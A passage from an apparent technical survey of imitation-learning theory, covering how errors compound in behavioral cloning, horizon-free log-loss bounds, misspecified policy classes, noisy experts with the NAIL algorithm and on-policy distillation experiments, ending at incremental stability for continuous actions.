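With a simulator, the learner can do better without querying the expert. Spencer and colleagues propose a family of algorithms called ALICE. One version runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates the ratio of the policy's visits to the expert's for each recorded state, and trains a new policy with more weight on states where the ratio is higher. It then repeats the process, because the new policy visits different states. Its regret is at most Hμ(ε + γ), where ε is now the reweighted error and γ is the error in the estimated ratios. The bound no longer contains the factor C, but large ratios are harder to estimate.

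Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real applications belong to the Goldilocks regime, while the standard benchmarks of their day were in the easy regime. A real task's regime also depends on how much data there is. A state that the expert visits once in a million episodes has a finite ratio, but a thousand recordings will almost certainly not contain it, and reweighting can't make up for a missing example. The toy car that settles 10 centimetres off centre shows that an infinite ratio doesn't imply failure.

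### Which rewards make errors compound

The value of μ depends on the reward as well as the road. If the score for driving along a cliff edge is the number of steps the car spends on the road, one mistake can lower it by H. If the score is instead the number of steps on which the policy does what the expert would do in the same state, one mistake lowers it by at most 1, as Ross and colleagues observe. This is because an expert who takes over after the mistake agrees with itself at every later step, even if the car has gone off the cliff.

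An imitation learner usually doesn't know the reward, so Swamy and colleagues define recoverability for an expert together with a set of possible action-value functions. The problem is recoverable only if no single action lowers the expected return too much under any function in the set. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the idea to several agents, who can make an unrecoverable mistake together, such as a car crash.

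Swamy and colleagues then compare methods by what they measure in training. Take a cliff with H = 100 and limit each method to an average discrepancy of 0.001 per step. If a method compares whole rollouts with the expert's, a fall adds to the discrepancy at every step the car then spends at the bottom. The policy can therefore fall at the start of at most one episode in a thousand, for an average loss of 0.1. In cloning, the same fall is only one wrong action in 100 steps, so the policy can fall in one episode in ten and lose 10 on average, much as in the ditch example. Up to constant factors, the worst-case regrets are Hε for comparing rollouts, H²ε for cloning, and μHε for methods like DAgger that compare actions on the learner's own states.

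Comparing rollouts seems to make μ irrelevant, but a small ε in its bound is harder to achieve. Swamy and colleagues describe an environment with a good state and an inescapable bad one. A policy that errs with probability 0.001 in the good state loses 4.8 over 100 steps, whichever method trained it, which is almost the same as the loss of the lost policy in the earlier arithmetic. To keep the loss proportional to H, the policy's error rate would have to fall as the task grew longer. The search can also be much harder. If there are two actions per step and every sequence of actions leads to a different place, matching whole rollouts over 100 steps means choosing among 2^100 trajectories, while comparing actions step by step involves only 200 options.

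### The limits of μ

Because μ is a maximum, a single dangerous spot sets its value for the whole task. Suppose the road has paved shoulders everywhere except on one bridge without railings, which the car crosses with 50 steps left. Then μ is 50, and with an error rate of 0.001 at every step, the bound μHε is 5. The identity, which weights each mistake by its effect where it happens, gives 99 × 0.001 × 1 for the steps with shoulders and 0.001 × 50 for the bridge, or about 0.15 in total. The maximum also includes actions that the policy would never take, such as a hard turn toward the edge.

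Another limitation is that μ describes the expert's ability to recover, but the learned policy is the one that has to recover. For example, a rally driver can recover from a skid that a small network can't. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) leaves open whether the expert's recovery is the right measure of difficulty when the learner cannot copy the expert.

Researchers seldom measure μ. Measuring it directly would mean putting the system in every kind of state, forcing every wrong action and letting the expert finish the episode, which is impractical on a real road. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) measures something related in PointMaze, a simulated maze. It uses rollouts imagined with a learned model to predict whether the policy will get back close to the expert's trajectory within 15 steps, then checks the predictions against the simulator. Predictions improved as the imagined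 rollouts got longer. This differs from μ because the learner, not the expert, does the recovering, and because recovery is measured by distance from the expert's path instead of lost reward.

A small μ also doesn't limit how many mistakes a learner makes. Foster and colleagues prove that with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and with μ = 1, every algorithm can have regret of order H/n after n episodes, even if it can query the expert. They also give an example where interaction helps even though μ may be as large as H. One state reveals which of two candidate policies is the expert's, but the expert never goes there. An algorithm that deliberately visits that state identifies the expert's policy within a few episodes, while cloning and DAgger never visit it and can still have regret of order H/n.

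Interaction can also reduce what the learner has to represent. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) give an interactive algorithm that only needs a model able to express the expert's action values, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy. They prove that, under the same assumption, learning from recordings alone requires an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class.

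## Proofs that cloning with log loss avoids the horizon penalty

So far, linear growth in regret has required an environment where mistakes are cheap and a policy that seldom errs in the states it reaches by itself. Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 that plain behavioral cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty without either condition, even at a cliff edge. After n recorded episodes, its regret is at most of order

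R·log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward in an episode, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and log is the natural logarithm. The horizon H does not appear in the formula. The theorem assumes a deterministic expert, a set of candidates that includes the expert's own policy, and training with log loss.

### Fitting whole trajectories one step at a time

A policy trained with log loss outputs a probability for every action. If it gives probability p to the action the expert took, its loss is log(1/p), which is about 0.1 for p = 0.9 and 4.6 for p = 0.01. Training chooses the policy with the smallest total loss over every step of every recording.

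This procedure looks at single steps, but it also finds the best fit to entire episodes. Under a policy π, the probability of a whole recorded episode is

P(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … ,

where the P factors come from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms are the same for every candidate policy, so they have no influence on which candidate comes out best, and the remaining terms are the log loss with its sign reversed. The policy with the smallest log loss is therefore the one that makes the recorded episodes most probable. Statisticians call this maximum-likelihood estimation. The learner estimates a distribution over complete trajectories, including the states, without knowing the dynamics.

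Foster and colleagues measure the quality of this estimate by the squared Hellinger distance. If P and Q are the trajectory distributions of the learned policy and the expert, then

D² = sum over all trajectories of (√P − √Q)².

D² is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no trajectory in common. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the recordings, maximum likelihood achieves

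D² ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ) / n.

To see why, take a wrong candidate at squared distance D² from the expert, and compute for each recorded episode the square root of the ratio between the candidate's probability and the expert's. The average of this number over the expert's episodes is 1 − D²/2. The recordings are independent, so the product over n of them averages (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). Minimizing log loss can select the candidate only if this product is at least 1, and the probability of that is at most the product's average. With |Π| candidates, the probability of selecting any candidate at least this far from the expert is at most |Π|·e^(−nD²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives the bound.

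The horizon H does not enter the argument because each episode counts as one sample, however many steps it has. The steps within an episode depend on one another, so a longer episode need not carry more information, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

### From distance to regret

Let ρ be the probability that the learned policy departs from what the expert would do at least once during an episode. The policy receives the same reward as the expert would in episodes without a departure and loses at most R in the others, so its regret is at most R·ρ.

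The value of ρ is the same whether the learner drives and the expert's choices are checked against it or the other way round, because both policies are in the same state until their choices first differ, like the two cars in the proof of the H²ε theorem. Foster and colleagues regard this symmetry as the critical step. It lets them move from the learner's states to the expert's without introducing a factor of H.

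Finally, ρ is at most D². A deterministic expert never produces a trajectory that contains a departure, so Q is zero for each such trajectory and its term in the Hellinger sum is just P. These terms sum to ρ, and the other terms are nonnegative. Foster and colleagues state the result with a larger constant, bounding regret by 4R·D².

For any two policies, regret is at most R times the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions, but that distance usually shrinks more slowly than D². Cao and Xie (2026) state in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that total variation is at most of order D² when the expert is deterministic, but in general only of order √D². If D² is 0.014, its square root is 0.12, more than eight times larger.

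This proof improves on the H²ε theorem by better estimating how many episodes contain a departure. It still allows every such episode to lose all its reward, so it does not show that a cloned policy recovers from its mistakes.

The older argument bounds the per-step error ε to order log|Π|/n, then bounds the chance of a departure by Hε. Foster and colleagues note that neither step can be improved alone, but the two worst cases do not occur together. The per-step error is as high as log|Π|/n when a candidate policy is wrong throughout a few rare episodes. The chance of a departure is as high as Hε when the mistakes are spread out, with at most one in each episode.

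A candidate policy that errs exactly once in every 500-step episode has a per-step error of 0.002. With a million candidates and 1,000 recordings, log|Π|/n is 0.0138. This is larger than 0.002, so the older argument cannot exclude the policy, which might lose all the reward in every episode. Yet a single recording is enough to rule it out, because the recording must contain a step where the expert acted differently from the policy.

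These proofs depend on their assumptions. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that noise in the expert's recorded actions can make the number of recordings needed grow exponentially with H, and Cao and Xie point out that log loss fails for deterministic experts with continuous actions.

### A million policies and a thousand recordings

With a million candidate policies, n = 1,000 and H = 500, log|Π| is 13.8 and the new bound is 0.0138·R, ignoring constants. The older bound, RH·log|Π|/n, is 6.9·R, which is useless because regret can't exceed R. The new bound falls to 1 percent of R with about 1,400 recordings, while the older one needs about 690,000.

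Including the constants loosens the bound but does not change the conclusion. At 95 percent confidence, D² is at most 0.034, so the argument above limits regret to 3.4 percent of R. The constants Foster and colleagues publish give a limit of 14 percent.

The bound depends on H through the total reward R and through log|Π|. If a delivery robot earns 1 for arriving and nothing otherwise, the reward is *sparse* and R is 1 however long the trip. If a car earns up to 1 for every step in its lane, the reward is *dense* and R equals H. With *parameter sharing*, where a network uses the same weights at every step, log|Π| need not grow with H. If the learner instead fits a separate policy for each step, with a million candidates each time, there are a million to the power H combinations and log|Π| is about 13.8·H.

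The table gives the bounds for H = 500 and n = 1,000, without constants.

| Largest total reward | Older bound, shared parameters | Log loss, shared parameters | Log loss, separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sparse) | 6.9 | 0.014 | 6.9 |
| 500 (dense) | 3,454 | 6.9 | 3,454 |

With dense rewards and shared parameters, the regret bound and the total possible reward both grow linearly with H, so the bound stays at 1.4 percent of that reward at any horizon. Under the older bound, the fraction of the reward that could be lost grew with H.

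With a separate policy for each time step and dense rewards, as in Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case, the regret bound is again quadratic in the horizon. If there are S states and A actions, the class of all time-dependent policies has log|Π| = HS·log A, so the bound is of order H²S·log A/n. If the expert's policy does not change over time, log|Π| is only S·log A. In the earlier case of 50 states, 100 steps and 10,000 recordings, with two actions, the bound is about 35 out of a possible 100 for time-dependent policies and about 0.35 for policies that stay the same.

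The quadratic lower bound and the new theorem are both correct, and they concern different sets of policies. Foster and colleagues stress that nearly all practical imitation learning shares parameters across steps, but sharing does not guarantee that log|Π| stays fixed as H grows. Some tasks need a more complex policy as they get longer, which is how the team explains the only simulated task where regret clearly rose with H.

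Real networks also have continuous weights, so |Π| is infinite. Foster and colleagues instead count the policies needed to approximate every member of Π, to a precision that becomes finer as H grows. For policies with a fixed number d of parameters, such as linear ones, D² is of order d·log(Hn)/n, which grows only logarithmically with H. For more flexible sets, whose complexity rises quickly with precision, the dependence on H can be polynomial. They leave the best possible rate for those sets as an open question.

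### How much of this is due to log loss

Part of the improvement comes from counting episodes instead of steps, and a simpler loss can also achieve this part. Suppose every candidate policy is deterministic, one of them is the expert's, and training finds a policy that makes no mistakes on the recordings. A candidate that departs from the expert in a fraction p of episodes matches all n recordings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a million candidates and 1,000 recordings, the chance that any candidate with p above 1.7 percent matches every recording is less than 5 percent. Foster and colleagues use this reasoning to show that cloning with the 0-1 loss also has regret of order R·log|Π|/n under these conditions.

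Log loss is preferable to 0-1 loss because it is less sensitive to imperfect training. If the optimiser ends with a 0-1 loss a small amount ε_opt above the minimum, regret can be as high as RH·ε_opt. With log loss, the same optimisation error adds regret only of order R·ε_opt.

This comparison depends on the units, however, because their 0-1 loss is an average over the steps of an episode and their log loss is a sum. A shortfall of 0.001 in log loss at every step adds up to 0.5 over a 500-step episode. If engineers can hold the per-step shortfall constant but not reduce it as tasks get longer, the factor of H returns for log loss as well.

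### When the expert varies its actions

With a random expert, a departure no longer signals a mistake, since two runs of the expert would differ from each other. Foster and colleagues therefore use a quantity that depends on how much the expert's random choices matter. Let V be the expert's expected remaining reward in a state before it picks an action, and Q the expected remaining reward once it has picked. The variance σ² is the expected sum of (V − Q)² over an episode. The regret of log-loss cloning is then at most of order

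√(σ²·log|Π| / n) + R·log n·log|Π| / n.

The variance σ² is zero for a deterministic expert, and also for a driver who takes different paths around a parked van from day to day, if all the paths are equally good. In both cases only the fast 1/n term remains. At worst, σ² equals the variance of the total reward, which is at most R²/4. In the running example, the square-root term can then reach 0.06·R, or 29 out of 500 with dense rewards.

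This term is smaller when single actions have little effect on the expected total. If no single action, good or bad, changes that total by more than μ̃, then σ² is at most μ̃²H. For μ̃ = 1, the square-root term in the example falls from 29 to 2.6. This condition is stricter than recoverability because it also counts actions that are better than the expert's. Foster and colleagues do not know whether the ordinary μ would be enough.

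The proof starts from the performance-difference identity, which writes regret as the average, over the learner's episodes, of a sum with one term per action. Each term is the expected reward lost by taking that action and then following the expert, instead of following the expert from that state. Over the expert's episodes, the sum has variance σ² and averages zero, because the expert's better and worse choices cancel. The Hellinger distance between the two episode distributions limits how much the sum's average can differ between them, provided the sum is rarely very large.

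This condition is the hard part, because the penalties in one episode could add up to as much as μ̃H. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert acts, the running sum almost never exceeds a logarithmic multiple of R. They stop the sum when it passes that level and count at most R for the rest of the episode. The learner's distribution is close to the expert's, so the learner's sum rarely exceeds that level either.

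The square root arises even in a simple example where the expert goes left or right with equal probability at the first step, and one branch gives a reward of 500 while the other gives nothing. The learner does not know which branch is better, so it copies the frequencies in the recordings rather than gamble on always going left. After 1,000 recordings, the observed frequency is typically off by about 0.016, so the learner gains or loses about 8 units of reward compared with the expert. This error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recordings.

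The same example explains an apparent conflict with Rajaraman and colleagues, whose bound for random experts falls in inverse proportion to the number of recordings. Their bound is on the regret averaged over all possible sets of recordings. At the fork, the lucky and unlucky sets cancel, so the average is zero. Foster and colleagues consider how large the regret can be for a set of recordings that is reasonably likely to occur. They prove that with three states, two actions and two candidate policies, any algorithm given n recordings can have regret of order √(σ²/n) with probability at least 1/8. With σ² = H², the largest value the theorem covers, getting regret below a fixed amount takes on the order of H² recordings, compared with H for a deterministic expert.

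Foster and colleagues prove a stronger result for text generation, treating a language model's training as log-loss cloning. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a *token*, a word or part of a word. For any expert and any reward in this setting, they construct a second policy so similar to the expert that no method working from recordings can do well on both, once n is large enough. The upper bound also applies to text. If the only reward is 1 for a right final answer, the bound does not explicitly depend on the answer's length. Other researchers have speculated that errors must build up when a model predicts one token at a time. Foster and colleagues suspect that the build-up seen in practice has more to do with difficulties in training, such as the choice of architecture, data and optimiser, than with a fundamental limit of the method.

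### Why queries to the expert do not help in general

For a deterministic expert and dense rewards, the log-loss bound is also the best possible, because it matches the regret of order H/n in Foster and colleagues' two-state environment. Each episode stays in the state where it starts, which is usually the common state and occasionally the rare one. The two candidate policies agree in the common state but choose different actions in the rare one, where each step earns 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the other.

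Suppose one episode in 1,000 starts on the rare road. The chance that 1,000 recordings include no such episode is 37 percent. A learner without one has to guess, and a wrong guess loses 500 units in one episode out of 1,000, or 0.5 per episode on average. Overall, the expected regret is about 0.09. The log-loss bound for two candidates, leaving out constants, is 0.35, so the two differ only by a constant factor.

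Queries do not help the learner here, because it cannot choose which road it starts on, and both possible experts would give the same answers on the ordinary road. Knowing the dynamics does not help either. Any mistake is easy to correct, with μ = 1, so the environment is very favourable to DAgger. Foster and colleagues conclude that no interactive algorithm can improve on log-loss cloning for every set of policies.

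An interactive learner may not save much effort by asking the expert only when it is unsure. Foster and colleagues test this with m roads instead of two, each equally likely to be the starting point. The expert takes the same action on all of them, or on all but one. The learner has to ask on most of the roads to find out whether there is an exception. If it asks in fewer than some fixed fraction of m episodes, its regret can be of order H/m, which matches cloning from m recordings up to a logarithm.

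Both results are stated in terms of episodes, whereas Li and Zhang's guarantee for DAgger is stated in terms of labelled states. With μ = 1, dense rewards and the numbers of the running example, 1,000 labels give DAgger a regret bound of 6.9, the same as cloning gets from 1,000 full recordings, which contain 500,000 labelled states. At one label per rollout, the learner still has to complete 1,000 rollouts of its own, during which it may crash. Li and Zhang also propose a hybrid that first discards every policy inconsistent with the existing recordings and then uses its labels to choose among the rest. They prove that its guarantee is not much worse than that of either source of data alone.

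### What interaction may still buy

Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice, but for reasons that depend on the problem. For example, when the learner has a separate policy for each time step, DAgger's regret bound has μ where the cloning bound has R. With dense rewards and μ = 1, the 3,454 in the table becomes 6.9, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Another case is an expert whose behavior is hard to represent but whose corrections are simple. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is a random choice with a complicated pattern, and a learner that gets it wrong can correct the mistake with an easy second action. Cloning has to learn the complicated pattern because the recordings contain nothing else useful, and the number of recordings it needs grows in proportion to log|Π|. DAgger can get the first step wrong, learn the correction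 and reach zero regret after a handful of episodes. The horizon does not explain this difference, since the task has only two steps.

Some interactive methods ask the expert for the value of each available action, as well as which one it would take. In a similar two-step task, a learner that acts at random reaches the correction state in about half its episodes, and seeing the values there once is enough for it to learn which actions lose nothing. Adding the values to the recorded demonstrations would not help, because the expert never visits that state.

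Several earlier experiments found that DAgger and its relatives beat cloning. Foster and colleagues see no contradiction with their results, because those experiments typically used other losses, such as hinge or squared loss, and did not separate the effect of the loss from that of interaction. Their lower bounds also do not rule out gains from interaction when the policy class lacks the expert's policy.

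Their analysis also assumes a single learner in a fixed environment. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studies two players with opposed interests, recorded playing an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither gains by deviating alone. An opponent who deviates can lead the cloned player into states that are absent from the recordings. In some games, any method that learns only from recordings remains exploitable even with unlimited data and known dynamics, whereas querying the expert removes the problem.

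## Imperfect experts and limited policy classes in the log-loss theory

The horizon-free guarantee for log-loss cloning assumes that the policy class contains the expert's policy and that the recorded expert acts the way the learner should. Both assumptions often fail. A driver may steer by a road sign passed ten seconds ago, which a network that sees only the current image can't do. Engineers who train a small language model on the output of a large one don't expect an exact copy. Drivers also make mistakes, and the recorded data includes them.

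### When no candidate matches the expert

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study the first failure, misspecification. They compare the trained policy with the best one in the class. Let D²_best be the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's trajectories and those of the closest candidate. They look for guarantees of the form

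D² ≤ C·D²_best + a term that shrinks to zero as recordings accumulate.

The number C is the *approximation ratio*. For a deterministic expert, regret is at most of order R·D², so C multiplies the regret that remains even with unlimited data.

For log loss, they prove that C is of order H·log W, where W is the largest ratio of the probability the expert gives an action to the probability a candidate gives it. If every candidate gives every action a probability of at least 1/10, W is at most 10.

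They also construct an example in which log loss does this badly with only two candidates. In terms of the car, with H = 100 and W = 10, each episode takes place in clear weather, in fog (23 percent of episodes) or on a signposted diversion (0.1 percent). Candidate A drives exactly like the expert in clear weather and fog, but on a diversion it gives the right action a probability of only 1/10 at every step. Candidate B is perfect in clear weather and on diversions, but in fog it gets the first action wrong one time in five.

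Candidate A departs from the expert in 1 of every 1,000 episodes and candidate B in 46, but B has the lower average log loss. In an episode with a diversion, A's loss is log 10, or 2.3, at each of 100 steps. This totals 230 for the episode and averages 0.23 over all episodes. B's loss in a foggy episode is only log(5/4), or 0.22, and its average is 0.05. With more recordings, minimizing log loss becomes more likely to select B.

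This happens because an episode can go wrong only once, while log loss adds a penalty for every step. If the task were twice as long, a diversion would add twice as much to A's log loss, so log loss would still choose B if fog were twice as common. With dense rewards, where R equals H, the worst-case regret therefore grows with the square of the horizon again. Here H² multiplies the fraction of episodes in which the best candidate goes wrong, whereas the ε in the H²ε theorem is a fraction of steps.

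Without a limit on W, there is no finite approximation ratio. If A assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000 to the right actions on a diversion, minimizing log loss can select a B that errs in a fifth of all episodes. If A assigns zero probability to one of those actions, a single recorded diversion makes A's loss infinite.

### A better estimator and its price

The recordings do contain enough information to choose A. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with the *ρ-estimator*, a method from statistics that compares candidates in pairs. For each recorded episode, let r be the probability that one candidate gives the whole episode divided by the probability that its rival gives it. The environment's own probabilities drop out, as they do with log loss. The first candidate's score for the episode is

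(1 − √r) / (1 + √r),

which lies between −1 and 1, with lower scores being better. The method picks the candidate whose worst total against any rival is lowest.

In the example, A's score against B is almost 1 on each diversion and −0.056 in each foggy episode, where positive scores count against A. The average over all episodes is 0.001 − 0.013, which is negative, so A wins. A diversion counts against A no more than any other lost episode would. With this method, the approximation ratio is a constant (68 in the proof) at any horizon.

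The calculation is trivial with two candidates, but with a neural network the learner would have to search for the best policy and, for each policy it considers, the rival that beats it most clearly. The score also involves a product of H ratios, so it doesn't split into separate terms for each step as log loss does. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore regard the method as impractical.

They offer two fixes that need less computation. The first deals with chance in small samples. A set of 230 recordings contains a diversion about one time in five, and a single diversion is enough for B to have the lower log loss. They therefore split the recordings into several parts, train a policy on each with log loss, and use the ρ-estimator only to choose among these few policies.

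The second repair suits a small model that learns from a large one whose probabilities are available. It mixes a little of the large model's probability into the small model's before taking the logarithm, so no step can produce a very large loss. This removes the dependence on W but not the factor of H.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no loss that works step by step can remove that factor in general. Their result covers any learner that fixes its policy for step 1, then step 2, and so on, even if it knows the expert's policy perfectly up to the current step. In their construction, however, the best candidate's distance from the expert is 2^(−H). For 100 steps that is about 10^(−30), so the error is still negligible after multiplying by 100. The diversion example doesn't have this weakness, but it applies only to log loss.

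A fast algorithm of some other kind might do better, though probably not by much. For a simple class of sequence models with fixed features, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a ratio that grows more slowly than every power of H, under the standard cryptographic assumption that finding a hidden parity rule from noisy examples is hard. This result does not rule out a ratio such as √H. When there are only two possible tokens, an algorithm that learns the sequence in blocks of K steps reaches a ratio of order H/K, but its running time rises steeply with K.

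### Whether queries help a learner that can't copy the expert

Spencer and colleagues showed that a learner with a limited policy class may need further access to the expert. Such access isn't always enough, because the barrier for step-by-step learners also applies to some interactive methods, including forward training. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other interactive methods can avoid it.

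Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, studies a stronger kind of help, in which the learner may ask for the expert's expected future reward after any action in any state. The learner only has to do nearly as well as the best policy in the class. If the class contains the expert's policy, the number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the class and polynomially with the numbers of steps and actions. If it doesn't, the number can be at least proportional to the class's *spanning capacity*, which measures how widely its policies can spread through an environment and is exponential in the horizon for some classes.

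### When the recorded expert slips

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* studies a different problem, in which the expert slips at random. It assumes that at each step the expert takes the intended action with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes an action drawn from a noise distribution. The noisy action is executed, so it affects the rest of the recording. The learner has to do as well as the expert would without slips.

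If the learner knows η and the noise distribution, it can add the same noise to every candidate policy and choose the noisy version that best fits the recordings. The noisy expert that produced the recordings is one of these versions, so the horizon-free theorem applies and the chosen policy closely matches that expert.

A policy can closely match the noisy expert and still match the clean one poorly. Suppose a mountain road has a junction at step H, and any slip before the junction puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the episode. Two candidate policies agree everywhere except at the junction, where one turns left and the other right. The expert slips with probability η at each step, so a recording reaches the junction with probability (1 − η)^(H−1). With η = 0.05, that is one recording in 160 for H = 100 and one in 27,000 for H = 200. A learner that has never seen the junction must guess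 which way to turn, and if it guesses wrong, it will take the wrong turn in every episode.

The researchers prove that, for any method that learns only from recordings, the number of recordings needed can grow like (1 − η)^(−H). If the clean expert is deterministic, the fitting method above needs no more than that, up to factors that don't depend on the horizon. The proof of this upper bound works backward from the last step. At each earlier step, the noise leaves the action unchanged with probability 1 − η, so going back one step shrinks the visible difference between two policies by at most that factor.

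The factor is the reciprocal of the share of recordings without a slip:

| Slip rate η | Recordings without a slip, H = 100 | Factor, H = 100 | Factor, H = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 169 | 28,500 |

The penalty is mild as long as η is below about 1/H. An expert with a factor of 169 completes fewer than one episode in a hundred without a slip, so it would be an unlikely choice for driving demonstrations. Large factors arise more easily in long texts. A slip rate of half a percent per token gives a factor of about 22,600 for a 2,000-token answer.

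The mountain road is also an extreme case, because every slip makes the rest of the recording useless. On a road with a paved shoulder, a driver who slips and steers back will still show the learner which way to turn at the junction.

### Asking the same expert on the learner's own states

On the mountain road, a learner that can query the expert needs only a few answers. Both candidate policies drive correctly up to the junction, so the learner can follow either one there without slipping and then ask the noisy expert which way to turn. If a slip at the junction is equally likely to produce either direction, each answer is right 97.5 percent of the time at η = 0.05, and a majority vote over three answers is wrong about once in 540 attempts. The expert slips as often as before, but a slip now spoils one answer instead of diverting the car.

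The general theorem compares the expert's noisy answers with the noisy answers the learned policy would give on the states it reaches. If these answers are close, the learned policy is close to the clean expert. For a deterministic expert, converting the first distance into the second loses a factor of order 1/(1 − η)², regardless of the horizon.

The researchers turn this into an algorithm called NAIL. It starts with equal weight on every candidate policy. In each round it drives with the weighted mixture, asks the noisy expert for an action at every state it visited, and raises the weight of candidates that make those answers likely. To come within a distance ε of the clean expert, it needs on the order of

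H²·log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²)

rounds. Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 multiplies this by 4, while the offline requirement at η = 0.05 rises by a factor of 169. NAIL's guarantee has a worse dependence on ε, however. For ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, it becomes better than the offline bound only somewhere between 250 and 300 steps.

A second algorithm has a much better guarantee for deterministic experts, and it doesn't need to know the noise. It requires that the slip rate be at most some α and that the noise give no single action a probability above ρ. The right action then has a probability of at least 1 − α, and any wrong action has at most αρ. The learner can tell them apart if the difference, 1 − α(1 + ρ), is positive. The number of rounds is of order

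log|Π| / (ε(1 − α(1 + ρ))²).

This doesn't depend on H. With α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the factor multiplying log|Π|/ε is 1.1, compared with about 190 for offline learning over 100 steps.

Some condition of this kind is necessary. If an expert's slips always go the same way and are frequent enough, no number of answers will show whether the expert intended them. When experts choose at random, noise can also hide a rare but deliberate action. The researchers prove that in this case a dependence on H is unavoidable unless the noise distribution stays within a fixed multiple of the probabilities the clean policies give to the actions they use.

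### Experiments with noisy teachers

The researchers tested these ideas on language models, where the expert is a *teacher* model and the learner a *student*. Learning from the teacher's feedback on text the student writes is called *on-policy distillation*. In the standard version, the student samples each token at random from its own probabilities. The versions based on NAIL have the student write *greedily*, always choosing its most probable token, and compare the teacher's and student's probabilities along that text.

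The first task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing out every running total. The teacher had learned to do this almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced each of its tokens with a random digit with probability 0.2, and once a total was wrong, they made everything after it random. Only about 0.3 percent of the recorded answers remained uncorrupted, or about 8,800 of the 3 million used for cloning. Cloning learned nothing useful. Both greedy versions reached perfect accuracy, while both standard versions of on-policy distillation failed, which suggests that querying the teacher on the student's own text isn't sufficient. A student that samples at random makes mistakes, and in this experiment the teacher answers at random after any mistake.

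With a clean teacher, cloning learned the task fastest. Cloning also did better with shorter sums and lower noise rates, and in some intermediate settings it learned faster with a little noise than with clean data. The researchers suggest that mild noise exposes the student to some unusual states, an effect that engineers also produce on purpose.

The second task was GSM-8K, a set of school math word problems. The teacher was Gemma3-1B-IT, which has about a billion parameters, and the student was a 270-million-parameter model from the same family, which started at 9.09 percent accuracy. The *temperature* of a language model controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. At temperature 1 the teacher solved 59.89 percent of the test problems, but at temperature 4 it solved none and often produced strings of random characters.

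Each method trained on the same 400,000 problems. With the temperature-4 teacher, cloning and standard on-policy distillation ended at zero, below where the student started. The greedy versions rose above 9.09 percent, so a teacher that never solved a problem could still provide useful token-by-token guidance. With the temperature-1 teacher, every on-policy method beat cloning by a wide margin, and the best reached about 40 percent.

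### How much of the practical advantage this explains

When the teacher and student have the same architecture, the student can represent the teacher's policy, so misspecification is a less likely reason for the success of on-policy distillation, and noise is a plausible one. The noise theory predicts a large gain when the teacher makes more than about one mistake per episode and those mistakes spoil the rest of the episode. The modular addition experiment meets both conditions by design, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how common it is. Nobody knows how often an ordinary teacher makes mistakes relative to the clean expert assumed in the theory.

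The temperature-1 result on GSM-8K needs another explanation, at least in part. The researchers think the small student probably can't represent the larger teacher, which would make the policy class misspecified. Log loss may then amplify the mismatch, but no theorem yet shows that on-policy distillation avoids this amplification. Noise is also unlikely to explain DAgger's success in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

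## Proofs of exponential error growth with continuous actions

The log-loss guarantee depends on episodes in which the learned policy never departs from the expert. When the expert chooses from a short list of actions, such episodes become common as recordings accumulate. But a steering angle is a real number, so the network will differ from the driver at nearly every step. Even outputting 2.001 degrees when the driver steers 2 counts as a departure. Every episode then contains a departure, however good the network is, and the guarantee only bounds regret by R, the most any policy can lose.

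In the worst case, more recordings don't reduce the Hellinger distance between the learned policy and the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner that estimates an unknown function from n exact samples at random points between 0 and 1, given that the function's slope never exceeds 1. Its average error can be of order 1/n, but in the worst case its chance of giving exactly the right value at a new point is zero for every n. The proof builds the function from cosine waves with random weights. If there are more waves than samples, the samples still leave a continuous range of possible values at a new point, so any single guess is almost surely wrong and the Hellinger distance stays at its maximum.

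The log-loss theorem would still hold for a finite list of candidate policies. But a network with adjustable weights can produce infinitely many steering functions. No finite list comes close to all of them in Hellinger distance, because that distance is as large for two angles a thousandth of a degree apart as for two angles 90 degrees apart.

The obvious remedy is to measure the distance between the learned action and the expert's. Suppose that changing one action by a distance d, with the learned policy acting afterward, changes the total cost of the episode by at most L·d. Then, by the performance-difference identity, regret is at most L times the sum of the on-expert errors over all steps. This bound is useful only if L doesn't grow quickly with the horizon.

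### Incremental stability

Whether L stays small depends on what the system does with a small disturbance. A system is *incrementally stable* if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two starting states x₁ and x₁′ and any two sequences of actions u and u′,

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ C·ρ^t·‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + sum over k = 1, …, t of C·ρ^(t−k)·‖u_k − u_k′‖.

The double bars denote distance. The first term on the right is the difference between the starting states, multiplied by ρ at each step. The second adds up the differences between the actions, each shrinking at the same rate. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, two runs that start together and whose actions always differ by 0.01 never get more than 0.1 apart. Simchowitz and colleagues use this exponential form, one of the strongest kinds of incremental stability.

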